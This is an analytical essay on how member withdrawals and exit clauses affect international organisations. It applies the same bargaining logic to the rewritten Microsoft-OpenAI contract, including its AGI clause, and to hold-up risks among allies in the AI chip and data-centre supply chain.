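In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, had held no full meeting for ten years or had closed its secretariat, unless another body had replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, 136 died. They used survival analysis to estimate whether a member's departure in one year raises the risk of the organisation's death in the next, after allowing for its size, region and purpose.

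An ordinary departure made no clear difference to the risk that an organisation would end, and neither did the number of members that left together. The loss of a founding member multiplied that risk by about five, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.4 to 20). Some founders also left organisations that were already failing. The United States and Brazil helped to found the International Tin Council but did not sign its new treaty in 1982, when new technology was reducing the demand for tin. The fall in demand probably explains both their decision and the council's end in 1990.

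An organisation was less likely to die after one of its largest economies left. Of 51 organisations that lost such a member, only five died. One suggested explanation is that the shock can bring reform or unite the remaining members. After the United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, taking a quarter of the budget with it, the organisation cut its staff and restructured. These reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more states followed over the next five years.

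The estimate for large economies is too extreme to take literally, since it implies that their departure almost eliminates an organisation's risk of death. Few organisations of any kind die in a given year, so a small group can easily have no deaths in the year after a departure. In the same study, organisations also did better when the departing state came back. This is weak evidence that returning helps, because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

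An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, looked at the leading power in each region, such as Brazil in South America or Australia in Oceania. Only two of the organisations that lost such a power later died. One was the International Bauxite Association, which lost Australia, producer of 30 per cent of the world's bauxite. The draft also found that an organisation's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left as when few or none did.

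The published study no longer finds that clusters have this effect. One reason may be that it leaves out two very small organisations, the G3 and the Central Treaty Organization. A body with three members ceases to exist by definition when one leaves, so including it would not show how departures affect organisations in general. But joint strategic projects are often that small, and Concorde, with two partners, would not have counted as an organisation at all. The finding that organisations survive departures therefore gives little reason to expect a three-member project to survive one. The bauxite association is a closer comparison than most of the sample, because one member controlled a large part of what the others needed.

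### Why founders write a right to leave

Many founding treaties have a clause that lets members withdraw. Huysmans, an economist, argued in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* (2018) that such a clause can substitute for a veto. A state with unusual preferences fears that the majority will change the policies after it joins. It can protect itself with a veto over the changes or a right to leave if they go too far.

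*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models this argument as a game. Suppose an organisation's original policies make it worth 50 to a like-minded majority and 20 to an outlying member. The majority can later adopt policies that shift value from the outlier to itself. If the outlier has no legal right to leave, leaving would reduce its payoff by 30 through legal trouble, disruption and lost reputation.

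| Outlier's protection | Amount the majority takes | Majority ends with | Outlier ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | −30 |
| A right to leave at no cost | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| A veto | 0 | 50 | 20 |

In each case, the majority takes as much as it can without driving the outlier away. The outlier foresees this and refuses to join without protection. It would prefer a veto, but a right to leave is just enough to make it join, and the majority keeps 70 instead of 50. So if the majority writes the rules, it offers the right to leave.

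Huysmans tested the argument on the convention that drafted a constitution for the European Union in 2002 and 2003. The EU had been replacing unanimity with majority voting since 1986, and ten countries, most of them formerly communist, were about to join. Average output per head was €8,571 in these countries and €29,124 in the existing members. The existing members would have 87 of the 124 votes in the council of governments, one short of the 88 needed to pass a law, so with the support of Cyprus alone they could outvote the other nine newcomers.

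He classified 94 delegates by whether their speeches and amendments supported an unconditional right to leave, and about a third did. After allowing for other differences, delegates from those nine countries were 54 percentage points more likely to support it than delegates from middle-income countries. For delegates from the richest countries, including Britain and Denmark, the difference was 46 points. This fits the theory, because a majority of middle-income countries could outvote the countries at either end of the income range.

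Huysmans could not classify the views of another 95 convention delegates from the same countries. If they kept quiet because they were happy with the draft, which already contained the right to leave, the 54 points fall to 32. Memories of Soviet domination may also explain some of the support. Huysmans allowed for this only in the three Baltic states, which had belonged to the Soviet Union, but Poland and Hungary also had reasons to fear a union they could not leave. The clause became Article 50 of the EU treaty, and Britain is the only member that has used it.

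The same pattern appears among 264 organisations that states founded between 1945 and 2014:

| Voting rule | Organisations | With a withdrawal clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, with one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

Withdrawal clauses are most common in organisations where large states have more votes, which is where small states most need protection. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans give the example of the International Monetary Fund in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. When its founders met in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that the small nations' right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on members with more votes. The correlation does not show that voting rules cause withdrawal clauses, because founders choose both at once. Two-fifths of the organisations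 that decide by unanimity also have a clause, perhaps because a veto offers no protection when circumstances change and the old policies stop working.

### Blackmail and notice periods

A right to leave may also invite blackmail. A member can threaten to use it whenever it wants a concession, especially if the others cannot tell whether it is bluffing. Massimo Bordignon and Sandro Brusco argued in 2001 that a federation may do better without an exit clause, because members gain more from a union they expect to last. Huysmans knew of only three federal systems that had one: the EU, Ethiopia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. He thought the right in Ethiopia probably existed only on paper. The island of Nevis, which has three of the eleven seats in its federal parliament, obtained a right to secede in the early 1980s and has never left.

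The game in *Insuring the weak* cannot settle this dispute, because only the majority makes proposals and all players know each other's payoffs. The outlier can resist a loss but cannot demand a gain. In practice, a clause that makes leaving easier helps a member do both. Daßler and colleagues themselves observe that declining Western powers now use vetoes and exit clauses to extort concessions, although founders intended these rules to reassure weaker states. However, they report that organisations with an exit clause do not seem to lose members more often than those without one.

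Founders can let members leave while making that right harder to abuse. Huysmans and Crombez give two common conditions on leaving, a penalty and a notice period. If a member would gain 30 by leaving and the others would lose 50, a penalty of 50 would deter it, but a member that stood to gain 60 would pay the penalty and leave. Sovereign states seldom agree to such penalties in advance, though the threat of damages similarly deterred Britain from leaving the Concorde project.

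Most organisations require six months to a year's notice before a member leaves. In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods are longer where members have trouble enforcing an agreement or committing themselves to it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on their work to explain how long notice could encourage states to join. Each state can leave if circumstances change, and knows that the others cannot leave suddenly. Some treaties also keep certain obligations in force after a state leaves. A state that leaves the International Criminal Court remains bound by cases already under way, and the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws.

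In a project with sunk assets, notice of withdrawal is useful mainly if it gives the other partners time to find a substitute. In the earlier aircraft example, a second source of engines weakened the engine builder, but the builder would keep much more of its leverage if developing that source took longer than the notice period. The year's notice in the space station agreement is probably too short to build and launch replacements for Russia's engines. Notice protects the others only if the departing partner also keeps working until it leaves, and a government can easily send fewer engineers.

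### Applying the record to projects with sunk assets

A legal right to leave protects a member less when most of its exit cost is economic. In the earlier example, the right reduced the outlier's cost of leaving from 30 to nothing. If 25 of the 30 were instead the value its factories would lose outside the project, the right would save it only 5. The majority could then take 45, leaving the outlier with −25, so it would still refuse to join. To join, it would need a veto, assets it can redeploy, or money in advance. Exit rights and vetoes are therefore poor substitutes for each other when partners have large specific investments.

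Returning to a joint strategic project is also harder. A state that rejoins an ordinary organisation may need to do little more than resume paying its dues, but Britain had to contribute to past development costs when it returned to Airbus.

The record also leaves out much of the leverage that partners have. Daßler and colleagues warn that exit clauses can matter even if members seldom use them, since a majority that expects a departure may hold back without being asked. In a hypothetical set of 100 members that could credibly leave, the others adjust their plans in advance in 70 cases. In the remaining 30, the member threatens to leave, and ten of those threats succeed. A researcher who studied only the threats would find a success rate of one-third, although the possibility of exit had worked in 80 of the 100 cases. News archives widen this gap because they omit threats that governments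 make in private.

The departures in the data are also a selected group. States mostly leave organisations they can do without, and they may be slower to leave one whose collapse would hurt them. The recorded departures therefore probably did less harm to both sides than random departures would. A partner that left a half-built project could do far more damage than these averages suggest, but it would also have more to lose, so such cases should be rarer.

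## Microsoft and OpenAI: a partnership contract that turned on an undefined term

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in July 2019. Neither has left, but they have rewritten their agreement several times. Until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the companies' chief executives disagreed in public about what AGI meant.

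### What each side committed

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider, according to Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*. In January 2023 it announced an investment of up to $10 billion more. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, puts the total commitment at $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026. Microsoft also built products on OpenAI's models, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office workers.

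Microsoft spent far more on data centres, although not only for OpenAI. The book value of its land, buildings and equipment rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026. Data centres can serve other customers, so much of this spending is redeployable. The Copilot products were more specific to the partnership, because Microsoft would have had to rebuild them around other models if it had lost access to OpenAI's.

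OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, more than its engineering, tied it to one supplier. OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft, agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and promised Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030, according to Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. Its models could run on other companies' computers, as they later did. Relying on Azure alone constrained OpenAI more as it needed more computing power.

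### A licence that ended at AGI

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI and then cut off Microsoft's access. The clause was meant to stop a single profit-driven company from controlling such powerful technology.

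Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. The article also lists questions the definition left open, such as whether a system must do the work or only be capable of it. Unlike the contract in Hart's coal mine example, which did not mention ash at all, this one named AGI. But it gave no clear test for AGI and left the decision to OpenAI, which would gain from declaring that it had been reached.

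Even a declaration that a court might not uphold could have been a useful threat. Suppose OpenAI's technology is worth 100 to Microsoft, and Microsoft would have only 30 left if it lost its rights and had to rebuild its products. If a court had a 30% chance of upholding the declaration, Microsoft's expected loss would be 0.3 × 70 = 21. Microsoft should be willing to give up as much as 21, plus the legal costs it would save, to remove the clause.

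In 2023 the companies added a profit test. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board determined that its technology could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share was $92 billion at the time, and Willison quotes a report that put the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion. OpenAI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for judging whether it could. Reports differ on whether this test replaced the board's broader judgement or added another way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Either way, it gave Microsoft some protection against a sudden declaration, although the companies could still dispute a profit forecast.

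### Employees threaten to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it agreed to hire him and other staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then said in a signed letter that they might resign and join him at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. They added that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return and most of the directors were leaving.

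The employees' threat to leave met both conditions in Clark and colleagues' game. Microsoft's offer gave them a credible exit, and OpenAI could hardly have continued if nearly all its staff had left. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive and controlled the company's assets, but in Hart and Moore's theory an owner has little power over people whose skills are indispensable.

The employees' skills were specific to OpenAI's models, which would normally have made it hard for them to leave. But Microsoft, unlike most other employers, could have offered them similar work, because it had a licence to those models and owned the computers they ran on.

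Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Many had a financial interest in OpenAI that would have lost value if the staff had left en masse, so they had good reason to prefer Altman's return to a new job and to protest before leaving. Some may have been bluffing, but the board would have lost so much from a mass departure that giving way made sense even if the threat was doubtful.

Microsoft also gained influence over a board on which it had no vote. According to Groza, it offered to hire Altman, pushed for his reinstatement, and then obtained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Britain's competition regulator, which investigated whether the partnership amounted to a merger, thought Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return. Microsoft's job offers improved the employees' outside option, which strengthened their bargaining position against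 the board.

The episode probably also weakened the AGI clause. The board still had the right to declare AGI, but directors now knew that the staff could force them out over a decision that threatened the company's future.

### More suppliers for OpenAI, more models for Microsoft

OpenAI soon needed more computing power than Microsoft supplied. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to an exception that let OpenAI use capacity from Oracle. Groza cites commentators who thought Microsoft's investors had to press it to accept. In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere after giving Microsoft the chance to supply it. The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture meant to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In March OpenAI made a deal worth about $12 billion with CoreWeave, a cloud company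 whose largest customer was Microsoft.

OpenAI had a good outside option in these talks because several companies wanted its business. Microsoft could have insisted on exclusivity, but it had a share in OpenAI's revenue and would have lost money if a shortage of computers had held back OpenAI's growth. Microsoft therefore gave up less than it seems by allowing other suppliers.

Microsoft had fewer alternatives. It hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the rival developer Inflection AI, and worked on cheaper models of its own. The Decoder reported that his team struggled to replicate OpenAI's models, and that he complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. Microsoft teams had trouble understanding techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. General Groves had similarly used the wording of the Quebec Agreement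 to limit what the British learned. A partner that licenses a finished product may still depend on the other partner to learn how to make the next one.

The contract itself also limited Microsoft's alternatives, because it reportedly barred the company from developing AGI of its own until 2030.

### The October 2025 agreement

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to pay a smaller share of its revenue. It also considered accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour.

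If the talks failed, the existing contract would stay in force. Microsoft would keep its revenue share and its licence, while OpenAI would have to give up or postpone its public offering. Microsoft therefore had less need to settle quickly, and in the bargaining models delay favours the more patient side. But the AGI clause made waiting risky for Microsoft, because a long delay gave OpenAI's board more time to declare that the company had reached AGI.

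OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the settlement on 28 October:

- Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.
- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
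- OpenAI would keep paying a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others.
- OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. Cooley and Spruyt recommended such a third party to reassure the weaker side, but here the larger company needed reassurance because the smaller one had held the right to decide. The Decoder noted that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

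The panel's decision also had fewer possible consequences than the board's once did. A declaration could no longer end Microsoft's access to models and products before 2032, so it could not disable Copilot. It could still end Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and the rights to research methods. Those methods would have helped Microsoft most to build its own models, but its access to them had the weakest protection.

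The $250 billion order protected Microsoft's spending on data centres when OpenAI became free to buy elsewhere. It works as a credible commitment only if OpenAI can pay. The order equals about five years of OpenAI's revenue at its late-2026 annualised rate of about $50 billion.

### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and that the two companies would build a system together for running AI agents on Amazon's cloud. The October contract had left Microsoft as the only provider of OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The Amazon system was "stateful", meaning that it keeps memory from one request to the next. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft and OpenAI explained that Microsoft's exclusivity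 covered "stateless" APIs, which keep no such memory.

This distinction might have become another AGI clause, because products that remember earlier requests were becoming more important and the line between the two kinds of product was debatable. Foley writes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) that Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Two months after the joint statement, the companies removed the restriction. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms on 27 April.

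| Subject | Before October 2025, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft approving the method for the profit test | An expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | AGI no longer affects the revenue share, and the announcement mentions no panel |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, to 2030 or AGI | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
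| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Selling OpenAI's products on other clouds | Restricted | Allowed, except for APIs | Allowed for all products |
| AGI developed by Microsoft | Barred until 2030 | Allowed | Allowed |

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue Microsoft earned from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products would normally appear on Azure first. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

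Both sides had better outside options than in 2023. OpenAI could use Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, although the contract still restricted what it could sell through them. Microsoft had its licence until 2032 and could build or buy competing models. Neither could easily have forced the other to accept much worse terms. According to Muppidi and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier told shareholders that the percentage it paid would fall considerably. The amendment instead kept the percentage and capped the total.

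The cap is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). If OpenAI pays a fifth of its revenue and earns $50 billion a year, it reaches the cap in just under four years, or in less than two if its revenue doubles. The cap therefore mainly limits what Microsoft gains if OpenAI grows quickly, while under the new wording Microsoft is paid even if OpenAI reaches AGI.

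Both sides wanted to end the link to AGI, which is odd given what their leaders had been saying. Altman described AGI as near, whereas Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such claims as benchmark hacking and proposed 10 per cent growth in the world economy as the real test. Suppose OpenAI would pay 60 by the end of 2030 without AGI, but only 20 if the panel verified AGI early. If Microsoft thinks the chance of early AGI is 10 per cent, it expects to receive 56. If OpenAI thinks the chance is 80 per cent, it expects to pay 28. Both should then prefer the old terms to a guaranteed payment of 38.

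Microsoft and OpenAI may have agreed to remove the clause because their private forecasts of AGI were closer to each other than their public ones. OpenAI, which might declare AGI, had reason to describe it as near, while Microsoft had reason to call it remote. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. The companies may also have wanted to avoid a dispute. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and investors would find it hard to value the company without knowing whether it would owe a fifth of its revenue. Because the companies changed several terms at once, it is impossible to work out how much each valued removing the clause.

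Shortly before the amendment, Reuters pointed out that other industries had learned to avoid vague triggers. Investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose money if a disaster occurs, once fought over what the bonds covered, and newer bonds often rely on measurements such as wind speed at a given place. Buyers of biotechnology firms tie later payments to regulatory approval by a fixed date. Microsoft and OpenAI ended up with a simpler trigger that depends only on the date.

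### Dependence after exclusivity

Microsoft now has sources of models besides OpenAI. It has put Anthropic's Claude models into parts of Copilot, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). It has also developed advanced models of its own (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). For the quarter to June, Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic.

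Microsoft has found substitutes for OpenAI's models faster than for OpenAI's spending, and it still depends heavily on OpenAI as a customer. In August, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70 per cent of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June. In the next quarter it was $10 billion, or about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

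On 4 December Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 per cent after a report that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months and was nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026) noted that slower growth could reduce both demand for Azure and the value of Microsoft's stake. Other technology shares also fell that day, so the report probably does not explain the whole decline.

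Microsoft is now in a similar position to the owner of the printing press whose main customer claims financial difficulty. If OpenAI could not afford all the computing it has ordered, Microsoft might have to accept less than the contract promises. Its protection would be what other customers would pay for the same data centres. That protection is good if only OpenAI is in trouble, for example because a rival has taken its customers and needs the capacity. It is much weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, because other customers would then want less computing too.

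The licence also causes friction on OpenAI's side. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mainly to use OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. Microsoft can choose which customers to sell the models to, except where the licence limits that choice.

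### Hold-up, or two companies that outgrew a contract?

A simpler explanation for these changes is that the exclusive deal suited OpenAI as a small laboratory but stopped suiting it once it needed more computers than any one supplier would build. Microsoft also wanted a choice of models for its products. On this view, the companies loosened the contract because both gained from doing so, without either having to exploit the other.

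This fits the changes to cloud computing well, since OpenAI obtained more capacity and Microsoft did not have to finance all of it. It also fits most of the April amendment, in which each company gave up some control over the other. If Microsoft had mainly been exploiting OpenAI's dependence, it would have had little reason to let OpenAI find other suppliers.

The simpler account explains the October 2025 agreement less well. Microsoft withheld its approval for a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted, and gained a longer licence and protection against the AGI clause. This was hard bargaining but only partly hold-up, because Microsoft's leverage came largely from money OpenAI still hoped to raise. OpenAI's power to declare AGI is closer to hold-up, because it threatened products in which Microsoft had already invested. OpenAI could use that power to seek better terms, although it never declared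 AGI.

Klein expected hold-ups to follow large surprises, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 was one. It raised the value of OpenAI's technology far beyond what either company had planned for in 2019, and within months they were competing for the same business customers. Most likely, growth made the old contract unsuitable, and each side's leverage determined what it received for changing it. In a passage that gives OpenAI as an example of its alliances, Microsoft warns shareholders that an arrangement may end early or need renegotiation if it does not allow for changing circumstances.

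### How firms differ from states

Microsoft and OpenAI could have taken their disputes to an American court, an option Britain lacked when the United States ended atomic cooperation. Both companies reportedly considered some form of legal challenge before settling. A court could have enforced a fixed revenue share without much difficulty, but it would have had more trouble deciding whether a machine was generally intelligent. The companies therefore had the least legal protection on the vaguest part of their contract.

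A firm can also own part of its partner. Microsoft owned about 25 per cent of OpenAI in June 2026. If it used its leverage to take an extra $10 from OpenAI, its stake would lose about $2.50 in value, leaving a net gain of about $7.50. The stake therefore discourages hold-up only a little. Governments can jointly own a plant or a company, but they cannot buy shares in one another.

Firms can also merge, but regulators limit this option. British, German and EU competition authorities examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and a full takeover would have attracted much closer attention.

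Substitutes are also easier to find in a commercial market. OpenAI added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as suppliers within two years, whereas NASA waited nine years for a Soyuz replacement. The difference would shrink if governments controlled who could buy advanced chips or build data centres.

OpenAI's employees could threaten to move to Microsoft within days because both companies were in the same country and Microsoft already had rights to the technology. Under a law like the McMahon Act, scientists in a secret government project could not take their work even to a partner state. Staff could still resign or refuse to work, but their outside option would be much worse than the one Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees in 2023.

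## Chips, machines and data centres: who could hold up whom in an allied AI effort

Allied governments building advanced AI together would have fewer substitutes than OpenAI had when it looked beyond Microsoft for computing power. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. American companies design most AI chips and own most of the data centres, but companies in allied countries make the chips and the machines that print them.

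### Who controls what

An American company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints it on silicon wafers. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly and comes mostly from South Korea. The finished chips go into data centres, where developers train and run models. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

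| Asset | Who controls it | How specific it is | Time to replace | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (US) | Fairly high: a design suits one factory process and one set of software | Several years | New designs are a flow; chips already sold keep working |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with key parts from the US and Germany | High, but any advanced chipmaker can use the machines | A decade or more | Installed machines are a stock; parts and servicing are a flow |
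| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Low for wafers, high for packaging | About five years | Flow |
| Memory (HBM) | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | High: nearly all of it goes into AI chips | Two to four years | Flow |
| Chipmaking materials | Mainly Japanese chemical companies | High: chipmakers tune each process to them | Months to several years | Flow, with small reserves |
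| Data centres | Mostly five American companies; the host state controls land and power | Buildings are fixed, chips can move | One to three years | Stock that needs a flow of electricity |
| Model weights | The developer | Low: a copy runs on many kinds of computer | Months for a leading developer, longer for others | Stock if the partner has a copy, flow if it has only online access |
| Researchers | Themselves, their employers, and governments through visas and clearances | Moderate | Years to train | Their work is a flow; what they have taught others is a stock |

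The replacement times are rough estimates that assume the new supplier has money and experienced staff. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production in 2019. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, using a process it already used in Taiwan.

Governments hold an important residual control right over most of these assets, because they can refuse an export licence even when a contract promises delivery. The companies would bear much of the cost of a refusal, so they may oppose their own government's threat to refuse a licence.

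How much a supplier would lose by cutting off American customers depends on who else would buy its product. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports that the four American designers in the table used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phone and computer makers took much of the rest. But the four designers used 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, even after TSMC had expanded it. If their orders stopped, TSMC could sell the wafers to others, though many of those buyers are American too. Most of its packaging lines would stand idle.

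High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even more closely tied to a few buyers. The four designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and by the end of that year it accounted for about two-thirds of their spending on chip components. All three HBM manufacturers have in effect sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in them. They would be prepaying for an investment that would serve few other buyers.

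CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts Japan's chemicals and optics among the main chokepoints. In July 2019, Japan used its chemicals as leverage in a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, tightening controls on exports of three chipmaking materials. Korean factories kept running, and Korean companies found other sources for some of the materials, but they still needed Japanese companies for the most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

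Most of the installed chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad, and host governments have the same kind of leverage over them as over American military bases.

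Model weights are more like the atomic research that Britain shared in 1941, because a developer cannot take back a copy it has handed over. It can, however, end online access at any time. Belfield considers both arrangements for an allied project. A partner with only online access would depend on the developer's continued goodwill, while a partner with a copy would need that goodwill only to get newer models.

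Belfield also names Britain and Canada as sources of talent. Their researchers may give them less leverage than this suggests, because many already work for American companies. Strict security could reduce that leverage further. He notes that many secret government facilities require staff to be citizens, and such a rule would keep allied researchers out of an American site unless the governments agreed exceptions.

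### What a cut-off would cost

A partner that stops receiving chips keeps those it already has, but it falls behind quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a partner's installed capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate, a year without new chips would leave it with 40 per cent of the capacity it would have had.

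This assumes that installed capacity grows as fast as sales and that the partner would have kept pace with the world. The first assumption is about right at present. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a separate November estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would leave the partner with 38 per cent. The example also assumes that no chips wear out and that the partner has none in storage and cannot smuggle any in. Smuggling can make a large difference. Epoch's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up roughly a third of its computing power.

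The table gives the share of its expected capacity that a partner would have at the end of a complete cut-off.

| Annual growth in capacity | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 90% | 67% | 44% |
| 2.5-fold | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 4-fold | 71% | 25% | 6% |

Growth also helps a partner recover once deliveries resume. In the second year it would normally have grown from 2.5 to 6.25, adding 3.75. If it can still add 3.75 after a year without chips, it ends the second year with 4.75, or 76 per cent of the normal level. A cut-off is therefore most dangerous if something decisive happens while it lasts.

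A threat from further up the supply chain takes longer to have an effect. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep using those it had. If chip deliveries then stayed level for a year instead of growing, a partner whose capacity would normally rise from 1 to 2.5 would add about 0.92 (the natural logarithm of 2.5) and reach 1.92, or 77 per cent of the normal level. This probably overstates the damage, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing wafer capacity. A halt in memory deliveries would hurt much sooner, because the designers already use nearly all the available memory.

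### What the allies could threaten

Belfield argues that allies' control of these resources gives them leverage over the terms of an American-led project. The allies would prefer to join it and share the costs. But if the United States insisted on excluding them, they might build AI without it, using Dutch machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could form the core of such a project. Even if the allies' project did not catch up, withholding their resources would slow the American project relative to China's.

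The flow of new chips is large enough for this in theory. Suppose the world's installed capacity is 100, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, the world adds 150. If the United States received none of it and China its usual tenth, the other countries would reach 18 + 135 = 153, more than twice the American total. In practice they could not do this, because most of the designs are American and they would not have enough data centres or electricity ready. The €100 billion would also be too little, since Belfield himself expects a leading data centre to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

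Belfield's main doubt is about defence. East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it. He doubts that these allies would provide their own defence or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to them. He calls a project without the United States a second-best alternative that might be credible enough to give the allies some leverage.

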